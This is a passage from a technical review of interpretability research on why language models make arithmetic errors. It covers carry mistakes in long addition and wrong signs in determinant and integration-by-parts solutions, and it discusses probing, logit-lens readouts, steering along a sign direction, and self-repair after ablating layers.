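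It doesn't matter for error detection whether the model or the probe combines the parts. One of the detectors reports an error when the probe for the model's output and the probe for the correct digit give different results. Detectors trained on plain sums were still more than 80% accurate on the steps of worked solutions to word problems.

Correcting the errors was harder than detecting them. When prompted to redo the steps that the detectors flagged as suspicious, the model corrected at most 11% of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on long additions and corrected 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B and 17.6% in Gemma-3-4B.

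### A limit on looking ahead

Carries near a boundary could also go wrong because the model uses too few of the digits to the right. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models estimate the carry into a column from only the column immediately to its right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds column receives a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. Under the proposed rule, the model then picks 0 or 1 at random.

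In this account, the model has no mechanism for longer chains of carries. Stronger activation wouldn't help, because the calculation never uses information from digits further right.

Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with sets of 100 sums that differed in how the carry arose. Both models had trouble with the hundreds digit exactly when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, showed the same weakness at the boundary between two tokens.

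They also calculated that a model following the rule would get 97.4% of the first digits right when adding two numbers. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With one, Gemma scored 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%.

The match is less exact than it looks because the 97.4% is based on all 19 possible totals of two digits being equally likely, when 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. If the tens digits are evenly distributed, the rule should give the right answer for 95% of sums. Gemma scored higher than that with both prompts, which suggests that it uses the units digits to some extent.

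As a second piece of evidence, linear probes predicted the upcoming tens digit much more accurately than the units digit while Gemma and Mistral wrote the hundreds digit. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24%. But an imprecise carry potential would give the same result. The units digit changes the potential of the hundreds column by only 0.01 per unit, so noise with a σ of 0.05 would hide most of that information.

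In practice, the noise account also implies a limit on how many columns the model can take into account. The column two places to the right can add at most 0.27 to the potential of a three-number sum, and the next column at most 0.027, which is less than the noise. The two accounts differ mainly in whether the influence of columns to the right stops abruptly after one column or fades with distance.

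### Which errors would separate the accounts

Sums of two numbers are poor material for this comparison. If the next column adds up to 9, the potential always lies between 0.90 and 1.10, so both accounts predict errors. Three numbers give more variety. The carry out of the next column is then uncertain only if its raw sum is 8, 9, 18 or 19, since at most 2 can arrive from further right. The table compares the predicted rates of wrong carries, with σ = 0.05 for the noise:

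| Raw sum of the next column | Carry potential | One-column lookahead | Noisy carry potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 9 | 1.15 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

The failed twelve-digit sum is one such case. The column to the right of the error has a raw sum of 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, which cannot produce a carry even with 2 arriving from further right. The one-column rule should therefore get the digit right. At a potential of 0.90, the noise formula predicts an error in only about 2% of sums. A single example from Qwen3 can't refute a rule proposed for Mistral and Gemma, but the 10,000 sums in the dataset would allow the full comparison.

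Larger models also make errors near carry boundaries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Many errors were "close carries", where the model carried from a column that totalled 9 or failed to carry from one that totalled 10. These totals include the incoming carry, so they correspond to potentials between 0.90 and 1.10.

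The same data could test the lookahead rule. A column can total 10 because its own digits add up to 10, or because they add up to 9 and a carry adds 1. Under the lookahead rule, errors can occur only in the second case, while under the noise account they can occur in both.

Bie and colleagues found that the models also often shifted one number by a few places and added digits from different columns, an error that has little to do with carries. This was the main type of error for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model making this error may still add each set of digits correctly. In an analysis like that of Wen and colleagues, such errors would look like failures of the raw sum.

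### Errors that accumulate in attention

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace failures on long, repetitive tasks to attention. Each step needs only a few tokens, for instance two digits and a carry, but the model also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over the length of the task, and a wrong token results when their total crosses a threshold. The predicted accuracy is

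a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With an invented r of 0.001, it can be compared with a model that makes errors independently at each digit, at a rate chosen to match at 30 digits:

| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
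|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 100% | 88% |
| 30 digits | 67% | 67% |
| 100 digits | 10% | 26% |

Accumulating errors barely affect accuracy on short sums, but accuracy falls steeply as the sums get longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using three models that write out their reasoning. On plain addition, the formula fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect that Pro switches methods depending on the length, because the formula fit its results when the prompt specified a method.

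They measured only answers, so they have no direct evidence that attention is responsible. Their best indirect evidence is a prompt that makes the model treat numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at multiplication than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. But the prompt also changes how the model calculates, so the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

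Length alone cannot explain the errors in Qwen3-4B, because they depend strongly on the carry potential even among sums of equal length. Attention errors could still be the source of the noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes diluted as the number of digits grows, and probes on Qwen3-4B's attention outputs showed the sharpest gains in reading the carry. If attention errors are the source, adding irrelevant digits to the prompt should raise σ and cause more errors near the boundaries, but not at potentials around 0.5. The one-column lookahead rule does not predict this change.

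Another test would hold the length constant and vary the number of close carries. Bie and colleagues found that these errors were largely consistent with each close carry failing independently with probability p, which would make a sum with n close carries correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Raju and Netrapalli report that a model of independent errors per output token does not fit their data well. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns only columns with close carries, while the second concerns all output tokens.

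### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

The noisy carry potential does not seem to extend to multiplication, where some small transformers lacked the intermediate sums. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, applied the formula to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B and got an R² of −1.74, a worse fit than assuming a constant error rate. Carry potentials in multiplication can reach 17, and each depends on several partial products, so a similar effect might be harder to see.

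The model's errors also had a different form. Across products of all sizes, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with about 44% expected by chance. A carry that is off by one always changes the parity, so it can't explain these errors. The model may represent a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, which would be another kind of imprecise intermediate value. But Bolton and colleagues looked only at outputs, and the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B.

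## Wrong signs in determinants and integrals

One wrong sign can spoil a long calculation even when every number is right. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, searched for the layers that produce wrong signs, then intervened in those layers to try to change the signs. They used five open-weight models: Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). All five wrote out their working, so each error occurs at one identifiable token in the middle of a solution.

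### A determinant with one wrong sign

To find the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix, a model can multiply each entry in the first row by the determinant M of the 3 × 3 matrix that remains after deleting that entry's row and column. It then combines the four products with alternating signs:

det(A) = a₁M₁ − a₂M₂ + a₃M₃ − a₄M₄

In one problem, the first row was −3, −4, −4, −3 and the smaller determinants were −115, −40, 30 and 6. The correct expansion is

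(−3)(−115) − (−4)(−40) + (−4)(30) − (−3)(6) = 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

Qwen got all four products right but wrote a minus before the third one. This turned −120 into +120, and the model's answer was 323.

The other task was integration by parts, which uses the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Applying the rule twice puts one subtraction inside another, as in x²eˣ − 2(xeˣ − eˣ). The last term should become +2eˣ, but a model may write −2eˣ.

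Agarwal and colleagues gave each model 1,294 integrals and between 675 and 4,050 determinants. Language models acting as judges kept a wrong answer only if its first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign, and a person reviewed the ambiguous cases. Adding correct solutions for comparison brought the total to 3,253 cases. The researchers used 1,000 to choose layers and held back the other 2,253 for testing.

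Before measuring each model on held-out cases, they recorded up to six predictions about it, each with a numerical threshold. The results met 23 of the 29 thresholds. Four of the six misses came from Gemma, where the layers they had chosen in advance were not the strongest.

### When the sign becomes visible

For each case, Agarwal and colleagues replayed the model's solution up to the token before the sign. They measured the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign. When the model wrote the wrong sign, the lead is the negative of the margin, so a lead of 5 is a margin of −5.

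They also used the logit lens to calculate the lead at every layer, applying the output vectors to the residual stream as if the model had to answer at that layer. They call an error confirmed if its final lead is at least 2 logits. Depending on the model and task, 70% to 100% of confirmed errors had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network. Correct answers followed the same pattern, except in Gemma's determinants. So did the signs of 48 plain subtractions such as 476 − 675, except in Gemma.

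The confirmation rule left out 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. In 60 of Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors, the sign the model had written did not score higher than the other sign on replay. This is odd because the models had always chosen their most probable token. The replay may have differed slightly from the original run, or the readout may have compared sign tokens in a different form from the one the model wrote.

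In some of the confirmed errors, the wrong sign's lead peaked early. In Qwen, 28 determinant errors had their largest lead before the first layer, because the token for a closing bracket already favours a minus. That lead then disappeared, and the final lead emerged only near the end of the network. In Gemma, a group of early layers copied minus signs from the text the model had just written. Only 26 of the 703 confirmed determinant errors (3.7%) had a lead that emerged before the last quarter of the network and lasted to the end.

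Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models compute the sign late, and argue that an error inherited from earlier layers would have been visible in the middle of the network. But the logit lens detects only information already aligned with the output vectors. In long additions, Wen and colleagues' probe could read the correct digit about six layers earlier. The models could likewise compute a sign in the middle layers in a form the logit lens misses. The result therefore shows when the sign starts to affect the output scores, which may be later than when the model computes it.

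### Fixed-sign layers and amplifying layers

Most of the lead comes from a few late MLP layers, such as 77 and 79 in Llama and 75 and 78 in Qwen, both of which have 80 layers numbered from 0. To see how these layers work, Agarwal and colleagues compared their logit contributions on cases where the model wrote a minus and cases where it wrote a plus. A positive number in the table means that the layer supported the sign the model wrote:

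| Average contribution to the lead, determinants | Wrong minus | Wrong plus | Correct minus | Correct plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | +1.72 | −1.02 |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | +2.76 | +3.38 |

Layer 75 in Qwen favours a minus in all four columns, even when the model correctly writes a plus. Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer a stamp. Layer 79 in Llama supports whichever sign the model writes, so they call it an amplifier. Layer 77 in Qwen opposes the model's stamps and adds most to the lead when the model writes a plus. The researchers suggest that Qwen wrongly writes a minus when this opposition is absent.

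The roles are less clear in the other models. Gemma's layer 58 favours a minus sign on wrong determinants but acts as an amplifier on correct ones and on integrals. In Phi, one of the two main layers is closer to a stamp and the other to an amplifier. Mistral's errors don't clearly fit either role.

The comparison doesn't establish that a layer is an "amplifier", because a layer that decided the sign itself would also agree with the sign the model wrote. Sorting cases by the written sign also makes agreement more likely, since the layers that supported that sign helped produce it. Qwen's layer 75 is more informative because it works against the written sign in a whole group of cases.

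None of the main layers always favours a plus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is because people mark a negative result with a minus, as in −67, but usually write a positive one without a sign. They have not measured this in training data, but they found that layer 78 already favoured a minus in Qwen before instruction tuning. There were also more wrong minuses (1,037) than wrong pluses (491).

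### Subtracting the sign direction

To change the signs, Agarwal and colleagues built a direction d̂ from the output vector for the minus token minus the one for the plus token, adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled to length 1. They then changed the output h of two late layers at the position where the model chooses the sign:

h′ = h − α(h · d̂)d̂

With α = 1, this removes the layer's direct preference between the two signs. With α = 3, it reverses and doubles the preference, so a layer that had added 2 logits to the minus sign's lead would now subtract 4.

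The table shows the held-out errors in which the model had written a minus, with α = 3. A case counts as flipped if the other sign takes the lead. The first column of percentages covers all confirmed errors:

| Model and task | Largest lead in last quarter | Flipped | Average change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | −5.4 |
| Gemma, integrals | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) | −4.0 |
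| Mistral, determinants | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | −1.0 |
| Mistral, integrals | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) | −6.1 |
| Llama, determinants | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | −4.5 |
| Llama, integrals | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) | −20.7 |
| Qwen, determinants | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | −8.1 |
| Qwen, integrals | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) | −7.2 |
| Phi, determinants | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | −9.0 |
| Phi, integrals | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) | −15.1 |

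A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 errors across both batches, so general disturbance can't explain these results. But 9 of Llama's 42 flipped determinants weren't repairs, because the correct sign was already ahead on replay and the subtraction put the wrong one ahead.

Phi has almost the highest share of late peaks but the fewest flips. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that finding where a model makes a decision does not show that the decision can be changed there. They cite Hase and colleagues, who had found a similar gap between locating and changing when editing a model's weights.

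However, their measure of location is coarse. The last quarter of Phi's network contains ten layers, and the contributions to the sign are spread over about fifteen. Phi's decision is easy to locate in time but harder to trace to particular layers, so its resistance is less surprising than it seems from the percentages.

The last column of the table shows that, on determinants, the subtraction changed the lead more in Phi than in any other model, but it rarely flipped Phi's sign because the wrong sign was so far ahead. In the cases used to choose the layers, the median lead on Phi's determinant errors was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less than 3 in Mistral.

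Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that subtraction works better on fixed-sign layers than on amplifying layers. Their held-out results don't support this well, because Llama, their clearest amplifying example, flipped more often on both tasks than Qwen, their clearest fixed-sign example. The size of the lead seems to predict flips better, at least for Phi.

### Removing "minus" rather than "wrong"

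If the direction represented an error, subtracting it should leave correct answers alone. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by making the same change to correct solutions. These results combine both batches of determinants, except that Llama's errors come only from the held-out batch:

| Determinants, α = 3 | Wrong minus flipped | Wrong plus flipped | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
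|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

In Llama, subtracting the direction made 95% of the correct minus signs wrong and none of the correct plus signs. It made correct minus signs wrong more often than it flipped wrong ones. The direction therefore represents the minus sign rather than an error, and using it to correct a model would do more harm than good wherever most minus signs are correct.

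This follows partly from how the researchers built the direction. They used the output vectors of the two signs, which contain no information about whether a particular sign is correct. The researchers leave open whether some other direction separates correct minus signs from wrong ones.

Llama's results don't perfectly fit a pure "minus" direction either, since the subtraction also flipped 29 of 68 wrong pluses. An amplifying layer would explain those flips, because reversing its output also works against a plus. But it would make it harder to explain why all 72 correct pluses stayed correct. They may have started with a larger lead. At the last layer, the median lead was 26 logits on Llama's correct determinants and about 7 on its errors, although the 26 also includes the correct minuses, most of which became wrong after the subtraction.

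### Copying in the average from correct runs

Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the output of a late layer in failed runs with its average over correct runs, but this repaired few errors. In Qwen, it changed the sign in at most 3 of 99 held-out determinant errors at any layer. In Llama, it changed the sign in 27 of 189 at layer 79, but in only 8 when the averaged runs had the same written sign as the failed run. With the same restriction, it repaired none at layer 77.

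Naganna and colleagues' cross-format patches repaired far more failures, but their donor was a solved version of the same sum. An average over many determinants contains no information about which sign a given determinant needs.

Matching donors by the sign they wrote makes the patch even less likely to correct the error. If the model wrongly wrote a minus, the matched donors are runs that correctly wrote a minus, so their average should favor the wrong sign. Donors that correctly wrote a plus would probably correct the error more often, but they would also supply the answer. So the patch's failure is weak evidence about whether the failed run had computed the correct sign.

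In the reverse experiment, Agarwal and colleagues copied the average from failed runs into correct ones. At layer 79 in Llama, this lowered the correct sign's lead by 3.1 logits on average but made none of the 130 answers wrong. At Qwen's two fixed-sign layers, it made none of the 141 answers wrong. They say that an error signal can be written into a correct run. Their strongest evidence is from Mistral, where 79 of 107 correct answers became wrong, but in that experiment they subtracted the sign direction instead of copying anything from a failed run.

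### Self-repair after an ablation

The ablation results are harder to interpret because a model can partly compensate for a removed component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played.

They compared how much each layer directly added to the top answer's logit with how far that logit fell when they removed the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers would also lose an input. For most layers it was smaller. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss.

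Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

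Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair has simpler causes besides backup components. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The final normalisation can have a similar effect. If the ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the model divides it by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining contributions to the logits. They roughly estimate that this alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

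Self-repair was seldom complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. A small drop after ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using it. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may be the ones a model compensates for best.

### Ablating the layers that write the sign

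Ablating one late MLP layer hardly changed the lead of the wrong sign in every model except Llama, where ablating layer 79 lowered it by 1.8 logits on determinants and 3.5 on integrals. Single attention heads had little effect in any model.

Ablating five late layers together had a larger effect in some models. For Llama on integrals, the average lead fell from 14.6 to 7.5 logits, while ablating random sets of five layers lowered it by only 0.3 on average across 40 sets. For Qwen on determinants, it fell by 2.5 logits.

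Agarwal and colleagues interpret this pattern as self-repair, but it could also arise if several layers each contribute part of the effect. The strongest single layer in Qwen's set lowered the lead by 0.46. Without any compensation, five layers with that effect would together lower it by 2.3, almost the whole 2.5.

Phi is the extreme case. When the researchers replaced the outputs of its fifteen most credited MLP layers with averages, the wrong sign's lead on determinants fell by only 1.34 logits, compared with the median of 17.8. On integrals, the same procedure increased the wrong sign's lead by 2.2 logits. These tests were exploratory and used only the first batch of 61 determinant errors and 40 integral errors.

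The fifteen layers contribute much more than 1.34 logits. Layers 37 and 39 together added about 2.8 logits to the lead on held-out determinant errors. In the first batch, they accounted for 19% of the support from MLP layers, so the total should be roughly 15 logits.

Self-repair could account for the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the averages still contained the preference for a minus. Phi wrote a minus in 94 of the 111 determinant cases in this batch, counting both right and wrong answers. If the averages came from cases like these, replacing a layer's output with its average would keep most of the layer's support for a minus.

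Layer 39 gives some evidence for this. It is Phi's last layer, so no later layer can compensate for it. The layer added 1.16 logits to the lead on held-out determinant errors, but ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.17. Subtracting the sign direction there with α = 3 lowered the lead by 3.55, about three times the layer's contribution, as expected without compensation. The paper describes its single-layer ablation as replacement by an average in one place and as removal of the part along the sign direction in another. These numbers fit the first description better.

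Repeating the fifteen-layer test with the sign component removed, or with averages taken from equal numbers of pluses and minuses, would show how much self-repair there is. Until then, the small drop does not establish that the rest of Phi's network could write the sign by itself.

Phi's signs do change when the intervention is strong enough. With α = 12, subtracting the direction at layer 37 alone flipped the sign in 12 of 57 determinant errors, and subtracting it at layer 39 flipped 29 of 40 integral errors. But the average push towards a plus at layer 39 was larger than the minus sign's lead in any of those 40 cases, so this shows little more than that a large enough push can change the sign.

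### What the study leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues scored the interventions at a single token. They could not check at scale whether correcting the sign led to a correct final answer, because the solutions ran to about 4,000 characters and often ended without a readable answer when α was high. They tested the origin of the minus preference in only one model. They also point out that the study covers one kind of failure in two tasks.

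The researchers say they predicted Phi's resistance, but they had already studied Phi on the first batch of cases. The prediction therefore shows that the result was repeatable, not that anyone could have foreseen it from the location of the sign-writing layers.

### Whether the correct sign exists upstream

The same sign-writing layers are active in right and wrong answers, at about the same depth and mostly in the same roles. Four of the five models can write both signs on both tasks. The exception is Qwen on integrals, where all 111 cases have a minus, whether the answer is right or wrong. Those results would also fit a model that always writes a minus at that point and has no mechanism for choosing the sign.

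In the determinant that Qwen got wrong, each product's sign depends on its position in the expansion, and the third product needs a plus. Qwen's fixed preference for a minus may have outweighed a correct sign computed in earlier layers. Those layers may instead have represented the correct sign too weakly, or the model may have lost track of its position, as Qwen2.5 7B did in the long multiplications that Li and colleagues studied. The late layers would look much the same in all three cases.

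Steering can't show whether the model computed the correct sign. There are only two signs, so any strong push towards a plus corrects a wrong minus either way. Amplifying heads with RASteer would not involve choosing the sign in advance, but it can also amplify a constant preference for one sign.

Researchers could use a probe to test whether the model computes the correct sign even when it writes the wrong one. They could train the probe on determinants the model solved correctly, with equal numbers of pluses and minuses, to predict the correct sign from the residual stream before the late layers, and then apply it to the failures. If the probe predicted a plus where the model wrongly wrote a minus, a missing computation would be an unlikely explanation. The probe would have to work across different problems and positions, so that it could not rely on the order of the signs.

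Qwen's layer 77 allows a more direct test of weak activation. Researchers could compare how much the layer contributes to the plus sign on failed determinants with how much it usually contributes on determinants where the model correctly wrote a plus. If the contribution was lower on the failures, raising it to its usual level, and no further, would show whether the weakness was enough to cause the error. If the contribution was normal, the fixed-sign layers or something else favouring a minus must have been stronger than usual, which would be interference.
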